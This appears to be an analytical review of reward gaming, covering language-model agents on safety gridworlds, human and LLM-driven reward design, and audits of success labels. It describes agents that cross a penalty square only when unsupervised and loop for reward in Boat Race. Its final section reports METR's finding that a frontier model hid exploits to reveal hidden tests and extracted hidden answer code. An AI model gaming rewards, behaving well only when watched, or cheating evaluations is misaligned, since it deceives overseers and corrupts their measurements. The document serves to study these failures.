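### The shortcut past the supervisor

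In Absent Supervisor, a three-step route to the goal crosses a penalty square, and a nine-step route goes around it. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the board shows the agent whether the supervisor is there. Crossing the square always lowers the hidden score by 30 points, but it lowers the visible reward by 30 points only when the supervisor is present.

| Policy | Visible reward | Hidden score |
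|---|---|---|
| Always take the long route | 41 | 41 |
| Take the long route only when supervised | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the shortcut | 32 | 17 |

The board was designed to detect the middle policy, and the 2017 agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. GPT-5-mini's scores of 28.09 and 13.39 are closest to those in the last row, minus a few points for extra steps. Çağatan and Zhao likewise report that all four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was present.

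The model lowers its average visible reward by taking the route the designer forbids, which weakens the case for calling the result gaming. It takes this route whether or not it is supervised, collecting a high visible reward in unsupervised episodes but a penalty in supervised ones. On average, its visible reward is 13 points lower than that of a policy that always goes around.

Sokoban shows why the size of the gap needs a similar check. The agent has to get past a box, and R\* subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can't get it out. Çağatan and Zhao don't count this board among those with a large gap between the scores, but the gap can't exceed 10 points here. The average gap ranges from 6.4 for GPT-5-mini to 9.5 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. An average of 9.5 means that Qwen3-235B-Thinking left the box in a bad position in at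 least 95% of its episodes.

### A hidden score above the visible reward

Subtracting the hidden score from the visible reward and treating a positive result as gaming can miss gaming in Boat Race. GPT-5-mini's visible reward is 9.43 and its hidden score is 12.66, so the result is negative. Yet in an episode that Çağatan and Zhao show in detail, the model spends every step after the 36th moving between the same two squares, and it writes in its reasoning that it has been going back and forth.

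The scoring rules explain the result. Racing earns an average of 0.5 visible points and 1 hidden point per step, while looping earns 0.5 and 0. An agent that races for 36 steps and then loops for 14 would get 25 visible points and 36 hidden ones. Its hidden score is 11 points ahead even though it spent more than a quarter of the episode looping. (GPT-5-mini's averages are lower than this because it also made moves that earned nothing.)

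Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, defines a "safety gap" as the visible score R minus the hidden score R\*, where zero means full alignment. In his 20-step version of Boat Race, an agent that races the whole time scores 10 visible points and 20 hidden ones, for a gap of −10. An agent that races for ten steps and loops for ten scores 10 on both, for a gap of zero. By this measure, the second agent would count as better aligned, even though its hidden score is lower.

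Subtracting one score from the other works on boards where R\* is R with a penalty added or a false appearance removed, as in Sokoban and Tomato Watering. On Boat Race the two scores use different units, so it is safer to compare each score with what the intended behaviour earns in 50 steps, which is 25 visible points and 50 hidden points. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 96% of the visible benchmark and 97% of the hidden one, so it was racing as intended. GPT-5-mini reached 38% and 25%, which suggests that it plays poorly and sometimes loops, not that it has mastered the exploit.

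### A high hidden score by accident

In Safe Interruptibility, the direct route to the goal crosses a square marked I. In half the episodes, an agent that steps on it is stuck there until time runs out, losing a point per step. The agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button marked B, a detour that adds four steps to the route. The designers want the agent to let people interrupt it, so it should not press the button.

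The hidden score therefore counts only episodes without a planned interruption. In those episodes, an agent that ignores the button scores 42 and one that presses it scores 38. The visible reward, however, strongly favours pressing the button. With a 50-step limit, pressing it earns 38 points every time, while ignoring it earns 42 half the time and −50 the other half, an average of −4.

Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a visible reward of −1.64 and a hidden score of 41.27, almost exactly what the ideal agent would get. The model did what the designers wanted, but Çağatan and Zhao found no sign in its reasoning that it understood it was being switched off. The reasoning treated the I as an object to collect. The model walked onto the square on purpose, and when the interruption froze it there, its reasoning concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

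The hidden score still correctly records what happened in those episodes, but it would be a mistake to use it to predict what the model would do on a board with a clearly labelled off switch. Rainbow also left the button alone in 2017, but theory had predicted this, because Rainbow's learning rule is unaffected by interruptions that override its actions, provided it learns from the action actually taken. That reason should hold on other boards with the same kind of interruption, whereas behaviour caused by misreading a letter might change if the symbol changed. An evaluator could check by changing the letters, or by telling the model what the square and the button do.

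It is just as easy to mistake a low score on this board for a sign of dangerous behavior. GPT-4.1-mini, with a hidden score of −45.92, evidently failed to reach the goal in most of its episodes. An agent that wanders until time runs out scores −50, while pressing the button subtracts only 4 points.

### Gaming or an unclear task?

The obvious objection to these results is that nobody told the models what to do. A model that sees a ring of arrows and no instructions doesn't know it is in a race, so it can't be cheating. The prompts that Çağatan and Zhao print strengthen this objection. They list recent boards and moves but have no field for the reward, so the models apparently couldn't see the score they were supposed to be gaming.

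Çağatan and Zhao responded by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in a further test on Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96 and its visible reward from −19.94 to 6.82. It still fell well short of the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved with no stated goal. They conclude that a missing instruction isn't the main cause of the failure, since a capable model can infer the task from the board.

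The test supports a weaker conclusion. Stating the goal closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so the missing instruction mattered a great deal. Because the models are different, the rest of the gap may be due to a lack of skill. Çağatan and Zhao also describe Qwen3-235B-Instruct's behaviour before the instruction as a clear exploit, but the agent was failing on both scores. It earned −19.94 visible points, while an agent that looped for the whole episode would have earned 25. GPT-5-mini, which they did observe looping, would have been a better subject, but they report no such test for it.

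Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether more computation would help. Giving Qwen3-235B-Instruct a larger output limit made no real difference; its hidden score was −10.2. Setting GPT-5-mini to its highest reasoning effort raised its hidden score from 12.66 to 21.2. They call GPT-5-mini's two scores comparable, although the second is two-thirds higher.

In 2017, Leike and colleagues responded to the complaint that their tests were unfair because an agent couldn't know that the bucket isn't a clever sprinkler system. They replied that the unfairness was deliberate, because designers do write faulty rewards and would like agents that follow the spirit of an objective rather than its letter. Fairness to the agent matters less when testing a reward function. If looping earns as much reward as racing, the reward function needs fixing whether or not the agent could have known better.

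### Training on the visible reward

The objection is much weaker once a model trains on the visible reward, because training then selects for whatever behavior increases that reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5, an older open model, in sizes of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO, an algorithm that runs a group of episodes (four here) from the same start and strengthens the choices made in those that scored above the group's average. Training did not use the hidden score.

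| Board and model size | Before (visible / hidden) | After (visible / hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50.0 / −56.0 | about 25 / 10, in two of three runs |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −62.5 / −62.5 | about 40 / 25, stopped early |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24.2 / −23.1 | about 22 / 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35.2 / −28.7 | about 22 / 0, stopped early |

The Boat Race result is a clear case of reward gaming. The trained models ended up in a loop that collected 88% of the available visible reward but made no progress around the track. The two smaller models ended up in the same loop.

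Both the visible reward and the hidden score rose with training in every row of the table, although Çağatan and Zhao summarise the training as failing to improve the hidden score and sometimes lowering it. The untrained models hardly ever finished anything, and learning to move sensibly helped them on both measures. The visible reward rose further, opening a gap between the two where there had been little or none.

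The rounded figures for Absent Supervisor suggest that the two larger models behaved differently. The 7-billion model's scores fit an agent that always takes the shortcut and wastes a few steps. That policy can score at most 17 on the hidden measure. The 14-billion model scored about 25, so it must have taken the long route in some episodes. Those were probably supervised episodes, because the gap of about 15 points between its observed reward and its hidden score matches an agent that crosses the penalty square in every unsupervised episode. If so, the larger model had largely learned to behave well only when supervised, which is worse in one respect than ignoring the supervisor, even though its hidden score was higher.

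The runs of the 14-billion-parameter model on these two boards are the weakest part of the evidence. Çağatan and Zhao ran out of budget and stopped them after more than 100 training steps, before the scores had settled, so either score could have moved further.

### Why the attempted fixes did not work

Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration. In their account, the models are competent enough to spot a nearby reward at once, so they settle on it before they find anything better. They tried four remedies:

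- GiGPO, a variant of the algorithm that also compares individual moves made from the same position, produced the same learning curves on the two boards where they tried it.
- A prompt that told the model to explore and to question the obvious move delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two changed nothing.
- A bonus for varied output had no useful effect at a low setting, and at a setting ten times higher the model wrote nonsense.

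The scoring rules suggest a simpler explanation. In Boat Race, a lap and a loop earn the same visible reward, so a model that discovered laps would gain no visible reward by continuing them instead of looping. In an unsupervised episode of Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns 47 visible points and the long route 41. With perfect exploration, a model would therefore learn to take the long route only when supervised, scoring 44 visible points and 29 hidden ones. None of the four remedies changes which behavior the visible reward favors, so none could be expected to close the gap.

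Poor exploration explains a failure on Island Navigation, a robustness board. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode, because drowning early loses fewer points than wandering for 50 steps. Reaching the goal would have earned far more, and one run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach it. R and R\* are the same function on this board, so both scores are low when the agent does badly. Better exploration could help here because the visible reward is higher for the right behaviour.

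### Learning from one-bit warnings

If the reward is at fault, the agent needs other information about what the designer wants. Gallego tested how little might be enough. In his method, a language model plans a whole episode in advance, then receives its visible reward and a single bit per step marking whether that step was dangerous, with no explanation or indication of severity. After three episodes, the model rewrites its own instructions in plain English and tries again. Its weights never change. Unlike Çağatan and Zhao, Gallego described how each board works, though not what makes a move unsafe.

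He ran three rounds with three random seeds, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on five boards. In Sokoban, both models typically raised their hidden score to 43, the score of the safe route, while models with fixed instructions typically stayed between 35 and 38. Claude's instructions came to include the rule that entering the box's square from the north is dangerous and from the west is safe. A person can read and correct such a rule but can't do the same with a trained network's weights. The method also removed all warnings in five office-style tasks built on the same principles, such as one in which closing support tickets without solving them earns extra visible reward.

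Gallego also makes the stronger claim that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. His main example is Boat Race, where Claude started with perfect laps but was going the wrong way after rewriting its instructions twice without warnings. The hidden score fell from 20 to −10, but the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the model had not found a way to game the reward. The results on other tasks are mixed. In a document-review task modelled on Absent Supervisor, both models reached the safe policy by reflecting on reward alone, while models with fixed instructions did not.

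The comparison also put the reward-only agents at a disadvantage by giving them false information. Their feedback included the line "No safety warnings" after every episode, even when they had done something dangerous. Leaving the line out would have been a fairer test.

The warnings come from R\*, so the agent learns from a coarse version of the score later used to grade it. Gallego argues, plausibly, that a person can often see that a step was wrong without being able to write a general rule. His results therefore show what an agent can do with a reliable monitor, and building one may be the hard part. When he tested false alarms by having half of all safe steps trigger a warning, the average hidden score fell by 15%, with no loss on some boards and a 59% loss in Absent Supervisor.

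Gallego expects missed warnings to do more harm but did not test them. His version of Absent Supervisor already contains some, because a warning is given only when a step loses more points on R\* than on R, and under supervision crossing the penalty square loses 30 points on both. Claude's final scores there imply that one run had no warnings and an average hidden score of 25, which is the average of two supervised shortcuts at 17 points each and one long route at 41.

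## How reward designers and robot simulators use the two scores

Pan and colleagues deliberately put flaws in their rewards, as did the designers of the gridworlds. People who write a reward for their own project want it to be right, but most of them design it by trial and error. They train an agent on the reward, watch what the agent does and adjust the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way.

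### A hungry agent and thirty designers

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward for a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls between some of the squares. The agent can move, eat or drink, but it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

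Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, and neither. Almost all participants (97%) shaped the reward, even though the true score is itself a reward of this form (0, 0, 1, 1) and every algorithm on offer could learn from it.

The researchers checked each final reward by calculating its best policy directly and comparing that policy's true score with the highest true score possible. This involved no trial-and-error learning, so a shortfall can't come from an agent that failed to learn. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. This means 53% of the participants had written a reward that failed to encode the task.

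One participant chose rewards of −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, which passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite ones. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is nearly always hungry but not thirsty, so it earns between 0.44 and 0.5 points a step while its true score is 0. An agent that does the task walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty and walks back to drink, turning round early if it gets thirsty on the way. If the food is 3 steps from the water, this earns about 0.66 points a step, ignoring discounting. If the food is 9 steps away, the agent gets thirsty before it arrives on 61% of its trips, and the average drops to about 0.42, which is less than it would earn by staying at the water. A designer who tested this reward only with adjacent corners would have missed the problem.

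Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each situation was. For example, being neither hungry nor thirsty would get 1, being both would get −1, and the other two situations would get values in between. Only 30% mentioned the total reward over an episode, which is what the agent maximises.

The participants had one hour, and most were students, including 17 doctoral students. Someone with a week might have caught the problem. But the task has only four numbers to set, and rewards for real robots and cars are much more complicated.

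### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm the designer tested it on. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that has memorised its training data. They used Q-learning, a simple algorithm, to train agents on 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty, and ranked the rewards by the true score the agents collected over 2,000 episodes of training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again.

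The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12. Agents trained with a reward of −1, −1, −1 and 0.1 collected about 94,000 points with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99. For neural-network algorithms, which take longer to train, the researchers compared 107 rewards that the participants had written. Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 between pairs of these algorithms.

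These correlations need careful interpretation because the score covers the whole of training, so a reward that leads to the right policy slowly ranks below one that leads there quickly. Each reward also had only ten training runs per setting, and noise lowers a rank correlation. In the most extreme example, the difference between algorithms shrank when the researchers repeated the test, but it was still very large. One reward had scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another; over 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000.

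Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the experts (15 of 22) overfitted their rewards. This excludes participants who tried only one reward or whose final reward failed even on the easy layouts. The criterion was also loose, because a participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had tried and dropped beat their final choice by 20,000 points on any of three standard algorithms. Over 5,000 episodes, that margin averages 4 steps per 200-step episode. Participants tried about four rewards each, so a typical participant had around nine chances to be counted as overfitting. The researchers also did not take into account which algorithm each participant had chosen, so their test can't separate overfitting from simply picking a worse reward.

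The finding matters most for comparisons between algorithms. If a team tunes a reward until its own algorithm does well and then runs a rival algorithm on the same reward, the rival is at a disadvantage. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the problem and one tuned to help a particular algorithm learn. An evaluator can then compare algorithms on the first reward, whatever each one trained on.

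### What published driving rewards prefer

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studies the rewards in 10 of them in detail. Only 1 of the 10 thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode, so the reviewers had to write to the researchers for the missing details. Researchers explained how they had arrived at the reward for 8 of the papers, and all 8 rewards came from trial and error.

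At least 13 of the 19 reward functions gave credit for a style of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, as well as for outcomes. Eight of the papers studied in detail did this. None of the 8 separated the shaping from the true reward, and only 3 reported the return of their trained policies. Most judged the policies by other measures, such as collisions, so a reader learns that the car crashed but not whether crashing increased its return. These papers had something like a ground-truth score but left out the proxy score, which takes no extra work to report.

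Designers can find a bad reward without training an agent. Knox and colleagues calculated the total reward for two imaginary trips, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. They could do this for 9 of the 10 rewards, and 7 of those gave the crash a higher total than staying parked.

The same method gives the level of crash risk that a reward allows. Suppose a reward gives 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Five successes and one crash add up to 0, so a car that crashes on one trip in six scores the same as a parked car. If each trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km. The reviewers roughly estimated how often drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds crash. Under all 9 published rewards, a car could crash more often than that and still score at least as well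 as a parked car. Under the strictest reward, it could crash 2,000 times as often as those drivers.

Lenient rewards may help early in training, when a car crashes constantly and a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start training with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves, while the true reward stays fixed. At least one of the papers was about a racing video game, where road safety isn't expected. But a policy's return under one of these rewards is weak evidence about whether it should be allowed to drive.

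Knox and colleagues turned their review into eight checks that a designer can run on a reward.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Remedy | A failure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping | The reward pays for a way of doing the task | Define the true reward separately and report both returns | A flaw |
| Preferences | It prefers an episode that people agree is worse | Change the reward to match | A flaw |
| Risk | It accepts more risk than people would | Change the reward to match | A flaw |
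| Loopholes | Trained agents repeat bad behaviour that pays | Stop paying for it | A flaw |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about has no effect on the reward | Add it | A warning |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | Merge or separate them | A warning |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to make agents perform better | Tune only the shaping, or correct how the reward measures outcomes | A warning |
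| Description | The paper omits part of the problem | Write it all down | A warning |

They found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect this is because designers adjust rewards by trial and error. A designer who sees a car driving in circles will fix the reward before publishing. The flaws that remain are ones a designer doesn't notice by watching, such as a car always keeping to the middle of the track when a racing line would be faster.

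### Scoring a reward by its ranking of trajectories

The check on preferences compares two episodes at a time and gives a yes or no. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend it to a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories (recorded episodes) from best to worst, and the reward ranks the same set by return. The coefficient is Kendall's tau for the two rankings:

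σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, Q is the number they put in opposite orders, X is the number tied only under the reward and Y is the number tied only for the person.

Their example uses the driving rewards of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, and adds a gamble that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. The gamble is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while a sensible person would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so σ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. If the penalty for a crash is raised above 90 points, the gamble is worth less than 0 and σ rises to 1.

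Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in tasks that never end, adding potential-based shaping or multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. A coefficient of 1 over every possible mixture of behaviours would mean that the reward was equivalent to the person's preferences, which is the strict condition in Skalse and colleagues' theorem. A coefficient of 1 on a dozen trajectories means only that the reward and the preferences agree on those trajectories. If none of them shows a car going round in circles, the coefficient can't give a lower score to a reward that encourages it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore advise collecting trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards, so that the set contains varied behaviour.

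The coefficient also gives every disagreement the same weight. It drops as much for a reward that makes a 10% risk of a crash worth taking as for one that swaps the order of two nearly identical trips.

In a first user study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They could all see a ranking of 12 trajectories attributed to a domain expert. The researchers had generated this ranking from the true score, which they also used to decide which reward was better. Without the coefficient or a plot of the rankings, participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient and 95% with both the coefficient and the plot. The study shows that the coefficient conveys good preferences efficiently, but it doesn't test the preferences of real experts, who make mistakes and disagree.

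Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, ran a harder test with human preferences. Another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched pairs of clips and marked the better landing in each. Five participants saw the return of both clips in every pair, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers trained agents on each final reward and counted a landing as a success if at least one leg touched down on the pad. The success rate averaged 63% for participants with the coefficient and 20% for those without it.

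The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it depends on very few people. The control group's average success rate was 0.20, with a standard error of 0.20. With five people and success rates between 0 and 1, one person must have written a reward that nearly always produced a landing, while the other four wrote rewards that almost never did. One more success like that would have raised the group's average to about 0.40.

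Tuning took a lot of work in both groups, with an average of 44 weight changes with the coefficient and 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained a neural network to produce a reward that maximises a smooth version of the coefficient. For each pair, this version compresses the difference between the two returns to a value between −1 and 1, so one mislabelled pair can't outweigh the rest. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, agents trained on these rewards did at least as well as those trained on rewards from the standard method of learning from preferences.

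### Eureka's loop

Eureka, a system that Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, hands the trial and error to a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such systems, breaks the process into stages. In Eureka they work as follows:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as Python code.
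2. The system checks that each function runs.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each function.
4. A fitness function, F, scores each trained policy on the task itself, for instance by its success rate.
5. The system keeps the reward function whose policy had the highest F. The model sees that function's code and score, along with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes the next batch.

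In one run on Meta-World's button-pressing task, the model wrote eight reward functions, and a policy was trained on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of episodes and the worst never did. Eureka kept the best policy's reward function, which had separate terms for reaching, pressing and centring, and the model revised it.

Eureka searches for the reward function R that maximises the expected value of F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that training produces from R. Each R is a proxy, and F is the ground-truth score. Eureka needs F because the returns of the eight policies are in eight different units. If policies were compared by return, one could rank first because its reward function multiplied everything by 1,000. F puts the policies on a common scale, as the true score did for the rewards in Hungry Thirsty.

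Rewards written by a model produce good results by this measure. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, tested Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot tasks. Policies trained on Eureka's rewards succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 74% for the dense rewards that people had written for the benchmark and 17% for a success-only reward. Eureka had an advantage over those people because it could try about 20 rewards per task with the specific algorithm used in the test and keep the best.

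### What counts as success in a robot benchmark

F usually depends on a success condition, which is a short piece of code. ManiSkill provides a yes-or-no indicator for each task, such as whether an object is within a set tolerance of its target, and Meta-World's conditions are similar. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) count a robot arm's attempt to open a cabinet as successful if the drawer is open by at least 0.35 in the simulator's units of length.

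Some robot simulators apply the success condition at every step and report the share of steps on which it holds. In a 500-step episode, a robot that has the drawer open from step 100 to the end scores 0.8, and one that takes until step 250 scores 0.5. A plain success label would treat them the same. The condition concerns only the drawer's position, so it would also hold if the robot knocked the drawer open with its elbow.

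Designers can add requirements to rule out some of these shortcuts. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the example of a robot that has to lift a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. Without the two-second requirement, throwing the cube past the target height might count as success.

Researchers who learn a dense reward from data also rely on the success condition. They usually test a learned progress score, such as the one in Fang and colleagues' *DenseReward*, by measuring how often robots trained on it succeed. This is more demanding than checking the score on recorded videos, because a score that looks sensible there can still teach a robot to hover beside a block. However, the measured success rate is only as accurate as the success condition, and some real benchmarks have conditions with errors.

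### When F becomes the target

Eureka optimises for F by repeatedly selecting the policies that score highest on it, even though no policy trains on F. Cardenoso and Caarls used a set-up in which Eureka trained 8 candidates in each of 5 rounds. Suppose each candidate has a 5% chance of producing a policy that meets the success condition in an unintended way, and does so more reliably than any proper solution. The chance that at least one candidate does this is 34% among 8 candidates and 87% among 40. Eureka would keep such a candidate because it would have the highest F.

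Detecting this problem requires a third score that wasn't used in the search. New test episodes wouldn't expose it, because the policy would meet the flawed condition on those too. Comparing the proxy reward with F wouldn't help, because both would be high.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment with a package-delivery task from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, Eureka's reward taught the robot to throw the package to the target. The throw satisfied the benchmark's success indicator, but the instruction was to push the package while staying in contact with it. The benchmark came without written instructions, so Lee and colleagues had written this one themselves from its definition of the task. Few people would want a package delivered by throwing it, but whether the throw counts as gaming depends on whether the instruction captures what the benchmark's designers wanted.

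### Removing the human-made score

Cardenoso and Caarls also object to F, but because a person has to write it. Eureka automates the search for a reward but still needs a person to define good performance, which may be the hard part of a new task. In their system, LEARN-Opt, a language model reads a plain description of the robot and the goal, proposes its own measures of performance and writes code to compute them. Three such evaluators vote on the best candidate in each round.

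LEARN-Opt and Eureka each ran ten times on five tasks, using a small language model, and new agents were trained on every final reward. LEARN-Opt's best run did better than the simulator's original reward on three tasks, including the cabinet task, where Eureka failed almost completely. Eureka's best run was slightly ahead on the other two, mostly within the margin of error. For both systems, the average run did worse than the original reward on all five tasks.

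Eureka's failure on the cabinet may come from the success condition. If none of the early candidates opens the drawer far enough, they all have an F of 0 and Eureka has no basis for choosing between them. The search over rewards then has the same problem as an agent trained on a success-only reward.

LEARN-Opt uses no human-made score within each run. But its results depend on taking the best of ten runs, and Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best run using measures they had written themselves, such as the drawer condition. Someone without such a measure would have ten rewards, most of them poor, and would have to rely on the model's own evaluators to pick one.

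Lee and colleagues replaced F with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. Their Reward Design Agent splits an instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind the package and placing both hands on it. The model scores each subtask in recordings of the trained policy and explains what went wrong. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score and rewrites it to fix the problems. In one round, the robot pushed the package with its torso. The model detected that the hands were hardly touching the package, and the next reward gave credit for forward movement only while both hands were in contact.

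The researchers reported both the benchmark's success rate and another vision-language model's score for how well the behaviour matched the instruction.

| Rewards from | ManiSkill: success / match | HumanoidBench: success / match |
|---|---|---|
| People (dense) | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.08 / 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 / 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 / 0.47 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.42 / 0.70 |

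On HumanoidBench, an evaluator who had only the success rate would have preferred Eureka. On the package task, the Reward Design Agent's success rate reached 100% early in the search, when its score for matching the instruction was still 0.30. That score rose to 0.68 over the following rounds, but the success rate could not reflect the improvement because it was already at its maximum.

The match score isn't fully independent of the search. The system selected rewards using one vision-language model's evaluation of the videos, and a second model from the same company scored the result. If both models miss the same faults, the score will be too high. The score also favours the Reward Design Agent over Eureka, which didn't use the videos.

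*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published systems under equal training budgets and found most of them surprisingly similar. It also tested 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. Two of these were scoring candidates by task success and keeping the checkpoint with the highest return under the reward it was trained on. On these tasks, choosing checkpoints by proxy return evidently did more good than harm, at least as the benchmarks measure it, although it can favour a policy that games the reward.

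The researchers combined simple choices into two new systems. One, ERA-U, relies on a vision-language model and has no access to the benchmark score during its search. Across 21 tasks, it still ranked above all but one of the published systems that do have access. However, the researchers had used the score to choose ERA-U's design, comparing 24 versions on four tasks. The ranking held when they left those tasks out.

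Two of the researchers then watched recordings and rated whether each robot had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. Their completion ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark score on Meta-World (0.78), but much less on HumanoidBench (0.26) and Assistax (0.36), a set of simulated care tasks. Part of the disagreement may come from errors in the ratings, because a video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing or exactly how fast it is moving.

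For the humanoid's walking and crawling tasks, the comparison used the benchmark's own hand-written reward as the score. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of it, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the researchers wrote simple programs by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much. In Assistax, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch also passed 75%, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The robot scored poorly on Assistax's second reward, which is based on what people would prefer.

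## Case reports of gaming and audits of success labels

The best-known examples of gaming are case reports, in which a researcher notices a trained agent doing something odd and publishes a description, often with a video. The most famous involves a boat in the racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the agent's reward was the game's own score for hitting targets. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing skill. Instead of finishing the race, the agent drove in a large circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

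A boat that completes the course normally cannot score as much as this one did, so longer training on the same score would not have helped. A second score for whether the boat crossed the finish line would have exposed the problem immediately.

A success label can be as hard to write as a reward. A robot rewarded for the height of a red Lego block's bottom face flipped the block instead of stacking it on a blue one. If an evaluator had used the same height to test for success, the flipped block would have passed. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller test would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

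They also describe an agent that was supposed to grasp an object and learned its reward from a person's feedback. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the person because it looked like a grasp on the screen. Using the same person's verdict as the success label would not have revealed the trick, although a second camera might have.

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 such cases from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. The collection shows that gaming happens in many kinds of task, through badly shaped rewards, misled human judges and simulator bugs. It can't be used to estimate how often gaming happens, because nobody knows how many agents people trained without incident. People rarely write up an agent that did its job, and they can't write up gaming that they never noticed. Krakovna and colleagues call these behaviours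 common, which may be true but needs other evidence. They also concede that there is no objective way to separate a bad trick from a welcome surprise, such as Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier language model from OpenAI, on a suite of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the suite as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length here means the time a person would need, not the time the model runs.

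METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, but its summary doesn't explain step by step how it detected cheating or give an error rate.

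| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts (three out of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 50% time horizon is therefore shorter than the length of these tasks under the first rule, equal to it under the second and longer under the third.

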